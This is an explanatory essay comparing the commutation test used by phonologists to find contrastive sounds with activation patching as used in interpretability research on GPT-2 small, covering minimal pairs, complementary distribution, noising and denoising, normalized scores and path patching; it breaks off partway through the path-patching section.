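# Commutation Tests and Activation Patching: Finding the Units an Output Depends On by Substitution

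## The two tests and the terms they use

In the commutation test, a linguist exchanges one element of an expression for another and checks whether the meaning changes. Replacing the "p" in the English word "pin" with a "b" gives "bin", which has a different meaning, so the difference between the two sounds matters in English. "Pin" and "bin" are a minimal pair, two words that differ in one sound and in meaning.

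Activation patching is a procedure in interpretability research, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A researcher runs a network on two inputs, copies the numbers that one part of the network computed in one run into the other run, and measures how the output changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The correct continuation is "Mary". If the second "John" is replaced with "Mary", the correct continuation becomes "John". The researcher saves the output of one small part of the model during the run on the first prompt and inserts it at the same place during the run on the second. If the model's preference then moves back towards "Mary", the choice between the names depends at least partly on what that part computed.

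In both procedures, the analyst changes one part of a system, lets the rest run as it normally would, and observes the effect on an outcome of interest. The procedures are similar in their logic. The reasoning behind patching comes from causal inference, and Zhang and Nanda cite the computer scientist Judea Pearl for it.

### Sounds and phonemes

No two utterances of a word are physically alike. Voices, pitch and speed vary, and the sound wave is continuous from one consonant or vowel to the next. Children learn to respond to some of these differences and ignore the others, and which ones they respond to depends on the language. English speakers hear "man" as the same word whether the pitch rises or falls. In Chinese, the syllable can mean "deceive" with a high rising pitch and "slow" with a falling pitch.

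English speakers pronounce "p" in more than one way. They usually release a small puff of air, called aspiration, after the "p" in "pin", but usually not when the "p" follows an "s", as in "spin". No two English words differ only in aspiration. A French speaker who says "pin" without it has an accent, but listeners still understand the word. Some other languages use aspiration to distinguish words.

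English and Menomini, a Native American language of the Great Lakes region, each distinguish words by a sound difference that the other does not use. English speakers hear the consonant in the middle of the Menomini word for "water" sometimes as a "p" and sometimes as a "b". Menomini speakers hear no difference, because voicing, the vibration of the vocal cords that separates "bin" from "pin", does not distinguish words in their language. A slight catch in the throat just before a consonant does distinguish Menomini words, but English speakers tend to miss it.

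A phoneme is a sound unit that distinguishes words in a given language. The same two sounds can belong to different phonemes in one language and to a single phoneme in another. Dresher, in *The Phoneme*, describes the underlying idea as the unity of sounds that differ objectively but function as the same. His example is Pitta-Pitta, an Australian language with three vowel phonemes, which linguists write as "i", "a" and "u". A phonetician listening closely will hear at least eight vowel sounds. The "i" resembles the vowel of "been" in some syllables and the vowel of "bin" in others, "u" varies in a similar way, and "a" has four versions that depend on stress and the neighbouring consonants. But a speaker has only three choices of vowel between an initial "m" and a following "rr": "marra" means "open", "mirri" means "little girl" and "murra" means "stick".

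The term "meaning" also needs narrowing. A listener can learn where a speaker grew up from a regional accent, and how the speaker feels from an angry tone. According to Fischer-Jørgensen (1995), in *Trends in Phonological Theory Until 1975*, the Prague School, a group of linguists active from the late 1920s, counted only differences of sound that can distinguish "intellectual" meanings. They chose that word to exclude signs of feeling and of social group. Anyone using a commutation test must therefore first decide which changes in the listener's understanding count.

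Linguists agreed that the phoneme was useful well before they agreed on what it is. Leonard Bloomfield, the leading American linguist of the 1930s, took it to be a feature physically present in the sound wave. Others took it to be a mental image of a sound. W. F. Twaddell objected in 1935 that phoneticians had found no such physical constant and that science could not test claims about mental images, and he concluded that the phoneme was a convenient fiction. His doubts about a physical constant have held up. Dresher recounts that Sheila Blumstein and Kenneth Stevens looked for constant acoustic marks of the features that make up phonemes in the 1970s and 1980s and, after some early successes, found that the marks varied considerably with context. Dresher sees no obstacle to treating the phoneme as a psychological unit, now that few linguists share Twaddell's view of what science may study.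 On any of these views, exchanging the first sounds of "pin" and "bin" shows that English distinguishes them, but not what kind of thing a phoneme is.

### The parts of a transformer

The language models in this comparison are transformers, a type of neural network that takes in a text and computes a score for every possible next token. A token is a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Zhang and Nanda ran their tests with the two names on GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It is much smaller than current models, but it is convenient for explanation because it has few parts and later transformers keep the same basic design.

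GPT-2 small turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, which passes through twelve layers in turn. Each layer has twelve attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it. The weights add up to 1, and the head combines information from the tokens in proportion to their weights. The MLP works on each position separately.

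Some heads in GPT-2 small copy a name from earlier in a sentence, such as the one about John and Mary, to the point where the model must produce a name. Kevin Wang and colleagues identified these heads and called them "name movers". Zhang and Nanda later found that, over 500 sentences of this type, the heads placed an average of 0.58 of their attention from the last token on the correct name.

The components communicate through the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Each component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it. Nothing overwrites the stream, so its final state at any position is a plain sum:

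final vector = starting vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLPs

For GPT-2 small, leaving aside some constants, the sum has 157 terms: the starting vector, 144 heads and 12 MLPs. The model rescales the final vector at the last position and multiplies it by a large matrix to get one number, called a logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. To convert the logits into probabilities, it raises *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. If the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John" by 2, the model gives "Mary" about 7.4 times the probability of "John". Researchers call this gap the logit difference and often use it to measure a patch's effect.

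An activation is the set of numbers that a part of the network computes for a given input. Training sets the network's weights, which then stay the same for every input, and patching does not change them. Because a head's output is a separate term in the sum, a researcher can replace it with its counterpart from another run without directly changing any other component. Later layers then compute new outputs from the altered stream, so the change in the logits reflects both the head's own contribution and the resulting changes in later components.

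### Where the names come from

Linguists used the commutation test before it had that name. In 1935, Nikolai Trubetzkoy, a central figure of the Prague School, published practical rules for swapping two sounds in the same position and seeing what happened to the word. Bloomfield also used replacement tests. The name came from Louis Hjelmslev, a Danish linguist who developed glossematics, a highly formal theory of language, with his colleague Hans Jørgen Uldall. Fischer-Jørgensen, who had inside knowledge of Hjelmslev's circle in Copenhagen, reports that other linguists then generally accepted his term.

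Scholars disagree about how much he added besides the name. Siertsema (1955), in *The Commutation Test*, complained that Hjelmslev had presented the test as entirely new when phonologists in London and Prague had applied it long before him. She thought his version differed mainly in secondary features, such as his extensive definitions of even the simplest procedures. Fischer-Jørgensen is more generous and credits him with applying the test to meanings as well as sounds. Anderson (2021), in *Phonology in the Twentieth Century*, illustrates this extension with the word "ewe". Replacing "female" with "male" in its meaning requires changing the word to "ram", which establishes "female" and "male" as separate elements of meaning in English. Anderson adds that nobody ever produced a substantial description of a language's meanings this way. Siertsema's complaint therefore seems fair for sounds,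 while the extension to meanings was new but remained mostly a proposal.

Hjelmslev divided language into two planes, expression (in speech, the sounds) and content (the meanings). *Glossematics and Contemporary Linguistic Theory*, his handout for lectures he gave in Austin, Texas, in 1961, defines two relations between elements of the same plane. If replacing one element by another can bring about a replacement in the other plane, the two elements have mutual *commutation*. If it cannot, they have mutual *substitution*. For example, "p" and "b" commute in English but stand in substitution in Finnish. The meanings "he" and "she" commute in English but stand in substitution in Finnish and Hungarian, each of which has a single pronoun for both. Hjelmslev thus uses "substitution" for an exchange that makes no difference in the other plane. The sections below use the word in its ordinary sense,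 the replacement of one thing by another, whatever the result.

The word "can" in his definitions means that one pair, such as "pin" and "bin", is enough to prove that two sounds commute. To prove that they do not, an analyst has to rule out every such pair in the language, including pairs nobody has thought of yet.

Patching has several names because several groups arrived at it with different purposes. Jesse Vig and colleagues brought it to language models in a 2020 study of gender bias and called their approach causal mediation analysis. In 2021, Atticus Geiger and colleagues used the term interchange intervention for exchanges that test whether a network's internal workings match a simpler causal model written by the researcher. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used a version they called causal tracing to look for the places where a model stores facts. Zhang and Nanda treat all of these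 as names for one technique, but warn that each paper tends to alter the input and measure the effect in its own way. Here, "activation patching" refers to all of these versions.

### Checking an analysis and finding one

Hjelmslev meant his test to check an analysis, not to discover one. He assumed that the linguist already knew the language and had a preliminary list of its units, arrived at by any convenient means. Hjelmslev (1961) said in *Hjelmslev lecture* that the actual work of describing a language must always be trial and error, and that the rules of his theory served as "a procedure of control". Anderson similarly argues that even if the analysis came to the linguist in a dream, the commutation test would still be needed to show that it was correct.

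A linguist studying an undescribed language has no list of units to check, and neither does a researcher with a newly trained network. Both make substitutions in the hope of finding the units. Interpretability researchers, for example, often patch every attention head in a model in turn and plot the results to see which heads have the largest effects. The linguist can ask speakers whether a word still means the same, whereas the researcher has to decide which differences in the logits count as a change in the behaviour under study.

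Either test directly shows only whether a particular exchange, made in a particular place, changed the outcome. Claims that a language has a certain phoneme, or that a certain attention head is part of how a model picks the right name, go further and rest on assumptions about the rest of the system. What may an analyst conclude about an unknown system from such exchanges, and under which assumptions?

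## How phonologists find contrastive sounds

To find the phonemes of a language, a phonologist transcribes some speech, collects words that differ in one position, exchanges the sounds in that position and asks whether the meaning differs. The phonologist then repeats this in other positions and groups the results into phonemes. Mid-twentieth-century linguists disagreed about almost every step. Yet when Fischer-Jørgensen compared the rival schools, she was astonished at how similar most of their finished analyses were. She concluded that they had all been aiming at the same units, which they recognized by intuition. If she is right, the agreement is weaker support for the procedure than it seems, because it may have come partly from intuition.

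### Collecting the words

Pronunciation varies between speakers, so the analyst first has to decide whose speech to describe. The British phonetician Daniel Jones limited each analysis to one person speaking in one style. The first transcription then needs more detail than the finished description will keep, because nobody starting on a language knows which differences go together. Dresher (2015), in *Contrast in Phonology, 1867–1967*, explains this with an example from the phonetician Henry Sweet, who compared the vowels of "bait" and "bet" in 1877. The vowel of "bait" is longer and tenser, and it ends in a glide towards a "y" sound. Each of these three properties can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations, but English uses only two. A speaker who produces any of the other six seems to be saying "bait" or "bet" a little oddly, never a third word. Sweet concluded that an everyday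 transcription needs to mark only one of the three differences.

When an analyst exchanges one sound for another, the rest of the word must stay constant. In *Two Types of Phonological Value*, Haas calls "pit" without its first sound a frame, "-it", which an analyst can fill to make "pit", "bit", "kit" or "hit". The frame also limits the word to one syllable with a single consonant before "it", which rules out "skit", "split" and "do it".

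In *Commutation test in action*, Akamatsu prefers words of one syllable, because longer ones may contain a boundary where a speaker could pause. He takes an example from Jones, "black tie" and "blacked eye". The phrases contain the same sounds in the same order, except that a puff of air, called aspiration, follows the "t" of "tie" but not the "t" sound at the end of "blacked". An analyst who ignored the word boundary would conclude that aspiration distinguishes words in English, and would count two "t" phonemes instead of one. Akamatsu also says the words should be stressed in the same place.

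A commutative series is a set of words that differ only in the sound filling one position. Akamatsu uses ten of them to find the consonants of British English. One series, which begins "pea, bee, fee", has words, or the beginnings of words such as "thief" and "zeal", for 23 of the 24 consonants on his list. It lacks only the "ng" of "sing", which never begins an English word. Another series, with "pawn", "born", "torn" and "corn", covers only 18. It has no word with the "z" of "zoo" or the "ch" of "chew", although both sounds begin plenty of other words. A single series doesn't show whether a sound is missing because the language never allows it in that position or because no such word happens to exist. Further series help to distinguish the two. Akamatsu sets no fixed number of series and expects additional ones to reveal less after a while.

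### Matching sounds across positions

Akamatsu quotes an example from André Martinet, a French linguist who adopted many of the Prague School's ideas. Martinet lists words that begin with 15 different French consonants, first before the nasal vowel of "ban" and then before the "oo" sound of "bout". The final consonants of these words are silent, so the words in each column below differ only in their first sound.

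| First sound | Before the vowel of "ban" | Before the vowel of "bout" |
|---|---|---|
| b | ban | bout |
| p | pan | pou |
| v | van | vous |
| f | faon | fou |
| d | dent | doux |
| t | temps | toux |
| z | zan | zou |
| s | sang | sou |
| j (as in "measure") | gens | joue |
| ch (as in "shoe") | champ | chou |
| g | gant | goût |
| k | camp | cou |
| l | lent | loup |
| r | rang | roue |
| m | ment | mou |

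Any two words in a column form a minimal pair, which makes 105 pairs per column. Each column establishes 15 units before its vowel. The columns don't establish that the "b" of "ban" and the "b" of "bout" are the same unit, because an exchange compares two sounds in one position, and these two are in different positions. They also differ physically, since a speaker already rounds the lips for the vowel while saying the "b" of "bout".

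Martinet matched units across words by how they differ from the sounds that could replace them. The "b" of "ban" differs from the "p" of "pan" in voicing, and from the "v" of "van" because the speaker stops the air completely for "b" but not for "v". The "b" of "bout" differs from the first sounds of "pou" and "vous" in the same ways. A property that distinguishes a sound from others in the language, such as voicing, is a relevant feature. For Martinet and Akamatsu, a phoneme is a bundle of relevant features. Akamatsu, for example, defines the English "p" as voiceless, labial (formed with the lips), non-nasal and plosive (formed by blocking the air and releasing it), and no single pair of words would reveal all four features.

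Twaddell worked out this kind of matching in detail. Dresher reproduces his treatment of "pill, till, kill, bill" and "nap, gnat, knack, nab". The "p" of "pill" ends in a puff of air, whereas Twaddell describes the "p" of "nap" as unreleased, with the lips still closed at the end. He first wrote out the properties of each consonant:

- "Pill" begins with a consonant that is labial, aspirated, voiceless and released. "Till" and "kill" differ from it only in where the tongue blocks the air.
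- "Bill" begins with one that is labial, unaspirated, voiced and released.
- "Nap" ends with one that is labial, unaspirated, voiceless and unreleased.

He then removed every property that all the members of a series share, because a shared property doesn't distinguish the words. This removed release from the first series, and the lack of aspiration and release from the second. He could also remove aspiration from the first series, since its voiceless consonants always have it and its voiced one never does. Both series then contain the same four entries: a voiceless consonant at each of three places in the mouth, and a voiced one at the lips. So the "p" of "pill" belongs with the "p" of "nap", the "t" of "till" with the "t" of "gnat", and so on.

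This works only if the two series contain the same contrasts. English has fewer vowels before "r" than before "t". Fischer-Jørgensen gives Twaddell's lists, which have eight words for the vowels before "t" ("bite, beet, bait, bet, bat, bot, bought, boat") and five for those before "r" ("pyre, pier, pair, par, pour"), so the two series cannot be matched one to one. Twaddell therefore counted the vowels before "r" as separate phonemes, which gave him a much larger inventory than anyone else's. Martinet also matched sounds by their features but did not draw this conclusion. Twaddell was more consistent, but he had to say that "beet" and "pier" have no vowel phoneme in common.

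Hjelmslev once proposed a more direct method, cutting a sound out of a recording and inserting it somewhere else. German has a soft "ch" in "ich" and a harsher one in "ach", and the vowel before it determines which one speakers use. An analyst could splice the soft "ch" in after the vowel of "ach" and see whether the meaning changed. Hjelmslev had to give up the proposal because, as Martinet and Fischer-Jørgensen both objected, a listener who hears a sound where it does not belong can only identify it by what it resembles. For example, Hjelmslev assigned the last consonant of Danish "kat" ("cat") to the same unit as the first consonant of "tal" ("number"), but Danish listeners would hear a "d" if someone moved the consonant from the end of "kat" to the start of a word.

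### Contrast, free variation and complementary distribution

Exchanging one sound for another does not always change the meaning, and some pairs of sounds never occur in the same position. Trubetzkoy's 1935 rules cover both cases.

If two sounds occur in the same position and exchanging them leaves the meaning unchanged, they are in free variation and belong to one phoneme. Dresher gives the example of "tap", which English speakers may end with a puff of air or with the lips closed. Both pronunciations are the same word, which differs from "tab".

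If exchanging two sounds changes a word's meaning or makes the word unrecognizable, the sounds belong to different phonemes. Trubetzkoy probably added the second condition because languages leave many possible words unused. Replacing the "i" of German "Lippe" ("lip") with an "a" produces another word, "Lappe". The same replacement in "Fisch" ("fish") produces "Fasch", which is not a word. Without the second condition, an analyst could not count the exchange in "Fisch" as evidence that "i" and "a" belong to different phonemes.

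If two related sounds never occur in the same position, and a rule determines where each occurs, they are in complementary distribution and count as variants of one phoneme. A standard example is the aspirated "p" of "pin" and the plain "p" of "spin". Trubetzkoy added an exception for sounds that can occur next to each other in a position where one of them can also occur without the other. In British English, "profession" begins with "p", "r" and a weak vowel, while "perfection" begins with "p" and the weak vowel, without the "r". The "r" and the weak vowel therefore cannot be variants of one phoneme, even if they meet the other conditions.

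The word "related" in the third rule is essential. The plain "p" of "spin" is in complementary distribution with the aspirated "p" of "pin", but also with the aspirated "t" of "tin" and "k" of "kin". English "h" and "ng" are the most frequently cited case. "H" occurs only at the beginning of a syllable and "ng" only at the end, so they never occur in the same position and a simple rule covers both. Distribution alone would make them a single phoneme, but no linguist believes they are one.

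Nearly all schools therefore required variants of a phoneme to be phonetically similar, but they struggled to say how similar. Fischer-Jørgensen prefers a formulation that Trubetzkoy gave with one of his examples, which requires the variants to share properties that distinguish them from all other sounds of the language. "H" and "ng" share only the property of being consonants, which many other sounds have too. The two kinds of "p" are both voiceless labial plosives, and no other English sound is. The criterion still leaves some cases unsettled. The plain "p" of "spin" is also in complementary distribution with the "b" of "bin", and if aspiration rather than voicing separates "pin" from "bin", it fits better with "b".

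The American linguist Charles Hockett doubted that analysts could always break sounds down into features with certainty. He asked instead whether a sound's surroundings could explain its form. Suppose a language has a fronted "k", made with the tongue further forward, before "i" and "e", and an ordinary "k" before "u" and "o". Speakers form "i" and "e" at the front of the mouth, so the two kinds of "k" are plausibly one unit that adapts to the next vowel. If the fronted "k" occurred before "i" and "a" and the ordinary one before "e" and "u", an analyst could still write a rule for where each occurs, but nothing about the vowels would explain the pattern, so Hockett would treat the two as separate units.

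Many American linguists also looked for symmetry among a language's sounds. Kenneth Pike would accept weaker evidence for a distinction between "k" and "g" if the language clearly distinguished "p" from "b" and "t" from "d", although he gave this argument only secondary importance. Zellig Harris used a similar argument to group plain "p" with aspirated "p" rather than with aspirated "t", so that one rule about aspiration covers "p", "t" and "k". Twaddell and Einar Haugen objected that such reasoning led to arbitrary decisions, and Fischer-Jørgensen thinks it can impose a symmetry that the language's established contrasts do not support.

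Similarity and symmetry are assumptions the analyst adds. Exchanging sounds cannot establish them, because two sounds that never occur in the same position cannot replace each other in ordinary words.

### Finding out whether the meaning differs

The simplest way to learn whether two words sound different is to ask a native speaker, whom linguists call an informant. In *When Intuitions Fail*, Labov (1996) recalls that in 1951 Harris and Carl Voegelin summed up the practice of an earlier generation as "Ask the informant". The answers are not always reliable. In *Near-mergers and the suspension of phonemic contrast*, Labov, Karen and Miller (1991) point out that spelling can persuade people that "latter" and "ladder", or "which" and "witch", sound different even when they pronounce them alike.

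Bloomfield's successors were also dissatisfied because they wanted linguistics to be an exact science and regarded meaning as too vague to build on. Harris decided that an analyst did not need to know what words mean, only whether one utterance repeats another. In his test, one speaker says "She's just fainting" and "She's just feigning" several times in a mixed order, and another guesses each time which sentence it was. If nearly 100 per cent of the guesses are right, there is a regular difference between the two sentences. If about 50 per cent are right, as expected by chance, there is none.

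The Norwegian phonetician Martin Kloster Jensen used a test of this type on 612 people from the area around Bergen to see who distinguished some words by tone alone, as people in parts of Norway do. Each person read six short sentences silently, then threw a die to decide which sentence's last word to say aloud. The six last words formed three minimal pairs. After 58 recordings, the speaker listened to the tape four times and said which sentence each word had come from, giving 232 answers.

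Most people scored either about 50 per cent or almost 100 per cent, as Harris's reasoning would predict. But 108 of them, about one in six, scored between 65 and 85 per cent. Someone guessing all 232 answers would rarely score more than seven points above or below 50. Most people with intermediate scores came from the borders of a central area where speakers made no distinction. Kloster Jensen concluded that a language can lose a contrast gradually. Trubetzkoy and Roman Jakobson, the other leading figure of the Prague School, had assumed that two sounds either contrast or do not. Fischer-Jørgensen considers this type of test the best available. The intermediate scores are a good reason to agree, since a yes-or-no question would have hidden them.

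A low score is harder to interpret than Harris supposed. Labov, Karen and Miller describe Dan Jones, a 16-year-old in Albuquerque, who said that "fool" and "full" were the same. But measurements of his speech during the test showed that he pronounced their vowels in separate ranges, with one exception. His girlfriend and her brother found it very difficult to tell his recorded words apart, but they got 83 per cent right. Labov and colleagues normally require 100 per cent for a pass and counted this result as marginal.

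In the Essex village of Tillingham, Labov tested whether three older residents could tell "line" from "loin" in recordings of one of them. The vowels clearly differed in height, but none of the three passed, including the man in the recordings. Phoneticians from elsewhere tend to hear such differences better than the speakers do. A score near 50 per cent therefore shows that listeners do not use a difference to identify words, but speakers may still make one. Linguists resisted this finding for a long time. David DeCamp had met such speakers in San Francisco in the early 1950s, and his examiners at Berkeley told him that he must have transcribed the data wrongly.

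Hockett tried to keep meaning further out of the test by asking informants whether two utterances *sound* the same, not whether they mean the same. Fischer-Jørgensen objects that this works only if people cannot hear the difference between free variants. Someone who noticed the two ways of ending "tap" would call them different, and the analyst would mistake free variation for contrast. A 1960 experiment with Spanish found an informant who could identify free variants. Hockett admitted that it was difficult to find informants who understood what "sound the same" meant.

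Bernard Bloch tried to do without informants. In his method, the analyst needs only a large body of transcribed speech and compares the environments in which two sounds occur. These may be identical, completely different or partly shared. The vowels of "bit" and "bet" share some environments but not others: English has "spit" but no "spet", and "fence" but no "fince". No general rule separates the shared environments from the rest, so the analyst can only list them word by word. Bloch took this kind of overlap as the sign of a contrast, because free variants should occur in identical environments and variants in complementary distribution in completely different ones.

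The method depends on accidental gaps such as "spet". A language with very simple syllables might use every possible combination of sounds, and then two contrasting sounds would have exactly the same environments, just as free variants do. In an earlier version, Bloch had compared whole sentences. People say "He sold his house" but hardly ever "He gold his house", so "s" and "g" would not occur in all the same sentences, whereas free variants eventually would. Fischer-Jørgensen replies that which words can occur in a sentence depends largely on their meaning, so Bloch was indirectly relying on meaning, which he wanted to exclude. The method would also take an enormous amount of work, and Bloch did not recommend it for practical use. In his own analyses he exchanged sounds as everyone else did, but insisted that this was only a shortcut.

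### Working on an unfamiliar language

Someone starting on an undescribed language does not know which exchanges are worth trying. A set of 24 consonants has 276 possible pairs, and each may need checking in several positions. Pike trained missionaries to write down languages that had no alphabet, and his manual *Phonemics* (1947) offers a way to narrow the search. Its charts circle sounds that might be variants of one phoneme. Pike called two sounds inside the same circle a suspicious pair, and the suspicion is stronger when the circle is smaller. For example, "p" and "b" are suspicious, and so are "p" and "f", but "p" and "m" are not.

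The fieldworker investigates the suspicious pairs and assumes the others are separate phonemes. Most linguists do the same without a chart, and don't look for words that differ only in "w" and "s", for example. This shortcut relies on experience with other languages. If two unsuspicious sounds were variants of one phoneme in some language, the fieldworker would probably never find out, because fieldworkers test only the suspicious pairs.

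One minimal pair is enough to show that the sounds in a suspicious pair contrast, but often there is none. Fischer-Jørgensen imagines a language in which "f" and "b" never occur in exactly the same environment, but there is no rule for where each occurs. Complementary distribution requires such a rule, so this case doesn't qualify. Most phonologists would count the two as separate phonemes, partly because treating them as variants would mean listing every word that has one or the other. A new word could also create a minimal pair at any time, or the linguist may have missed an existing one, which is quite likely in the first months of work with a small vocabulary.

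Pike gave instructions for cases where the analyst has no minimal pair. The analyst finds the two sounds in closely similar surroundings and asks whether the remaining differences between the words could account for the difference between the sounds. If they could not, the sounds belong to different phonemes. Minimal pairs are good evidence but not required. Akamatsu, in *The Commutation Test and Minimal Pairs*, likewise calls their use incidental to the test.

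A minimal or near-minimal pair can also mislead if it depends on a borrowed word. In Mazateco, a language of Mexico, "t" and "d" are variants of one phoneme in native words, and only "d" occurs after "n". Speakers then borrowed the Spanish word for "hundred" and pronounced it "siento", with a "t" after the "n". By the usual rules, the language now had a contrast. But Pike and Charles Fries reported that native speakers still responded to the two sounds as if they were the same. The two linguists assigned the borrowed words to a separate system. Haugen replied that loanwords can be identified only by their history, which an analyst of the present-day language is not supposed to use.

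Trubetzkoy thought he had another way to show that two sounds contrast without a minimal pair. German "h" and "ng" never occur in the same position, so no two words can differ only in those sounds. But both contrast with "p", as in "hacken" and "packen", and "Ringe" and "Rippe". Trubetzkoy called this an indirect opposition and concluded that "h" and "ng" were different phonemes. Bloch and George Trager argued similarly about English, using the chain "singer, sitter, letter, leisure" to separate the "ng" of the first word from the middle consonant of the last. Jones approved of their argument.

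Fischer-Jørgensen was amazed that the mistake had passed from one phonologist to another. She showed with four German words that the same reasoning would turn all variants in complementary distribution into separate phonemes:

1. "Rechen" ("to rake") has the soft "ch". Exchanging it for "t" gives "retten" ("to rescue"), so the soft "ch" contrasts with "t".
2. Changing the vowel of "retten" gives "rotten" ("to rot").
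3. Exchanging the "t" of "rotten" for the harsh "ch" gives "rochen" ("smelled"), so the harsh "ch" contrasts with "t" as well.

The two kinds of "ch" are a standard example of variants, since the vowel before them determines which one occurs, as in "ich" and "ach". Trubetzkoy's reasoning would make them different phonemes. Each step in the chain is a real difference between words, but the second step is a mistake because it changes the frame from "re-en" to "ro-en". The soft "ch" contrasts with "t" in the first frame and the harsh "ch" contrasts with "t" in the second, but one "ch" never replaces the other while the rest of the word stays the same. German "h" and "ng" do belong to different phonemes, but this is because they are too unlike to be variants of one, and comparing them through "p" does not strengthen that argument.

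## How activation patching is carried out

A phonologist exchanges one sound and keeps the rest of the word the same. Activation patching also starts from two inputs that differ in one respect, but the exchange takes place inside the network. The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The expected completion is "Mary", the indirect object, or the person who receives the drink, so the paper calls the task indirect object identification.

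The researcher compares two inputs. The clean input produces the behaviour under study, and the corrupted input is an altered version of it, for example with the second "John" changed to "Mary".

### The procedure

1. Run the network on the clean input and store the activation of every component at every token position.
2. Run the network on the corrupted input and record the output.
3. Run the network on the corrupted input again, but replace the activation of one component at one position with the stored clean activation. Let the network compute everything after that point as usual.
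4. Measure how far the output has moved from the output in step 2.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other component and position.

The two inputs should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other. Steps 1 and 2 take one run each, but step 3 takes a separate run for every replacement. Patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads at each position of a 15-token prompt takes 2,160 runs for a single pair of prompts.

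Researchers usually average over many pairs, because the result from one pair can depend on accidents of its wording. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives the example of GPT-2 small, where a fixed part of the model raises the logit of "John", a more common word than "Mary", by about 1 relative to that of "Mary", whatever the prompt. This bias cancels out if the researcher also runs each pair with the clean and corrupted prompts exchanged.

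Nanda took a prompt of this kind, changed the second "John" to "Mary" to corrupt it, and patched the whole residual stream at one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, only the patch at the changed name restored the clean answer. Patches before that name had no effect because the two prompts are identical up to there. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last token, where the model produces its answer, without passing through any of the words in between.

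This shows where the network carries the information about who is giving the drink, but not how the network uses it. The network might detect at the second "John" that the name is a repeat, and send that fact to the end of the sentence. Or it might send the name "John" itself to the end of the sentence and rule it out there. Nanda points out that either would fit these results.

### Noising and denoising

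The procedure above puts a clean activation into the corrupted run, which is denoising. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run. Let Y(x) be the measured output on input x, and M(x) the activation of component M on that input. Let Y(x, m) be the measured output when the network runs on x but the researcher sets M's activation to m. The definitions that Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give for the two effects then become:

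denoising effect = Y(corrupted, M(clean)) − Y(corrupted)

noising effect = Y(clean) − Y(clean, M(corrupted))

Denoising tests whether one clean activation restores some of the behaviour, while noising tests whether corrupting that activation impairs it. Nanda regards successful denoising as the stronger evidence, because a single activation then changes the answer. But a clean activation contains the results of the network's earlier computations on the clean input, so denoising a late component can restore the behaviour even if the earlier components it depends on are still corrupted.

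According to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, noising is now the usual way to measure a component's importance. Noising and denoising the same component can have different effects because the rest of the network processes a different input in each case.

### The normalized score

The usual measure of the output is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56 in favour of the correct name across 100,000 prompts of this type. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other. GPT-2 small ranked the correct name above the other in 99.3 per cent of the prompts. The correct name's average probability was only 49 per cent, since other words can also follow "to".

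The gap between the clean and corrupted runs varies from one pair of prompts to another. To compare patches, researchers often express the effect as a fraction of that gap:

normalized score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after denoising, the score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch has moved the logit difference halfway back to its clean value. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it restored the clean value. For noising, the same formula gives 1 if the patch does no damage and 0 if it lowers the logit difference to its corrupted value.

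In this example the patch also switched the model's higher-ranked name from "John" to "Mary". The score alone is not enough to determine this. If the clean, corrupted and patched values were 4, −6 and −1, the score would still be 0.5, but the model would still rank "John" higher after the patch.

A score of 0.5 also does not mean that the component is responsible for half of the clean answer, because scores for different components need not add up to 1. In Nanda's example, a patch at the changed name in an early layer and a patch at the last token in a late layer each restore almost all of the clean answer, because the same information passes through both places in turn. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1. With the first set of numbers, a patched value of −3 scores about −0.17 and a patched value of 5 scores about 1.17.

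A very small change can produce a high score. If the clean and corrupted values are only 0.05 apart, a shift of 0.05 scores 1. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) therefore checked their results by leaving out cases where the two values were less than 0.10 apart. The score also depends on how the researcher corrupts the input and measures the output.

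### Path patching

The effect of an ordinary patch includes the changes it causes in later components, so it does not show whether a head acts on the logits directly or through other heads. Patching heads one at a time can also miss important ones. When Zhang and Nanda tried it on GPT-2 small, counting a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, they found only one of the three name movers that Wang and colleagues had identified. Zhang and Nanda concluded that finding the whole circuit, the set of components and connections proposed as the mechanism, had required both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

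Path patching replaces only what one component sends to another. Wang and colleagues did this in four runs:

1. Run the network on the original prompt and store the activations.
2. Do the same with the altered prompt.
3. Run the original prompt with the sending head's activation from the altered prompt. Keep all other heads at their original outputs, and record what the receiving component would now take in.
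4. Run the original prompt once more, and give the receiving component the recorded input. Let everything after it respond as usual, and measure the logit difference.

Since the other heads' outputs cannot change in the third run, the recorded input reflects only the change that reaches the receiver without passing through another head. The outputs of the MLPs in between do change, so this version counts routes through them as direct.

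If the receiver is an attention head, the researcher can also choose which of its inputs to change. A head computes a query at the position where it is gathering information, and a key and a value at each position it could read from. The better a key matches the query, the more attention that position receives. Changing a query or key therefore affects where the head attends, and changing a value affects what it copies from there.

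Testing this precise takes a lot of computation. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other. Each receiving head has three inputs, so there are 28,512 connections to test, and more if the researcher tests token positions separately.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the technique to any set of paths from the input to the output. They explain it with a network of two layers, f0 and f1, each of which adds its output to a running total:

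output = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path: through both layers, through f1 alone, through f0 alone, and through neither. The researcher can give each path its own copy of the input:

output = f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0

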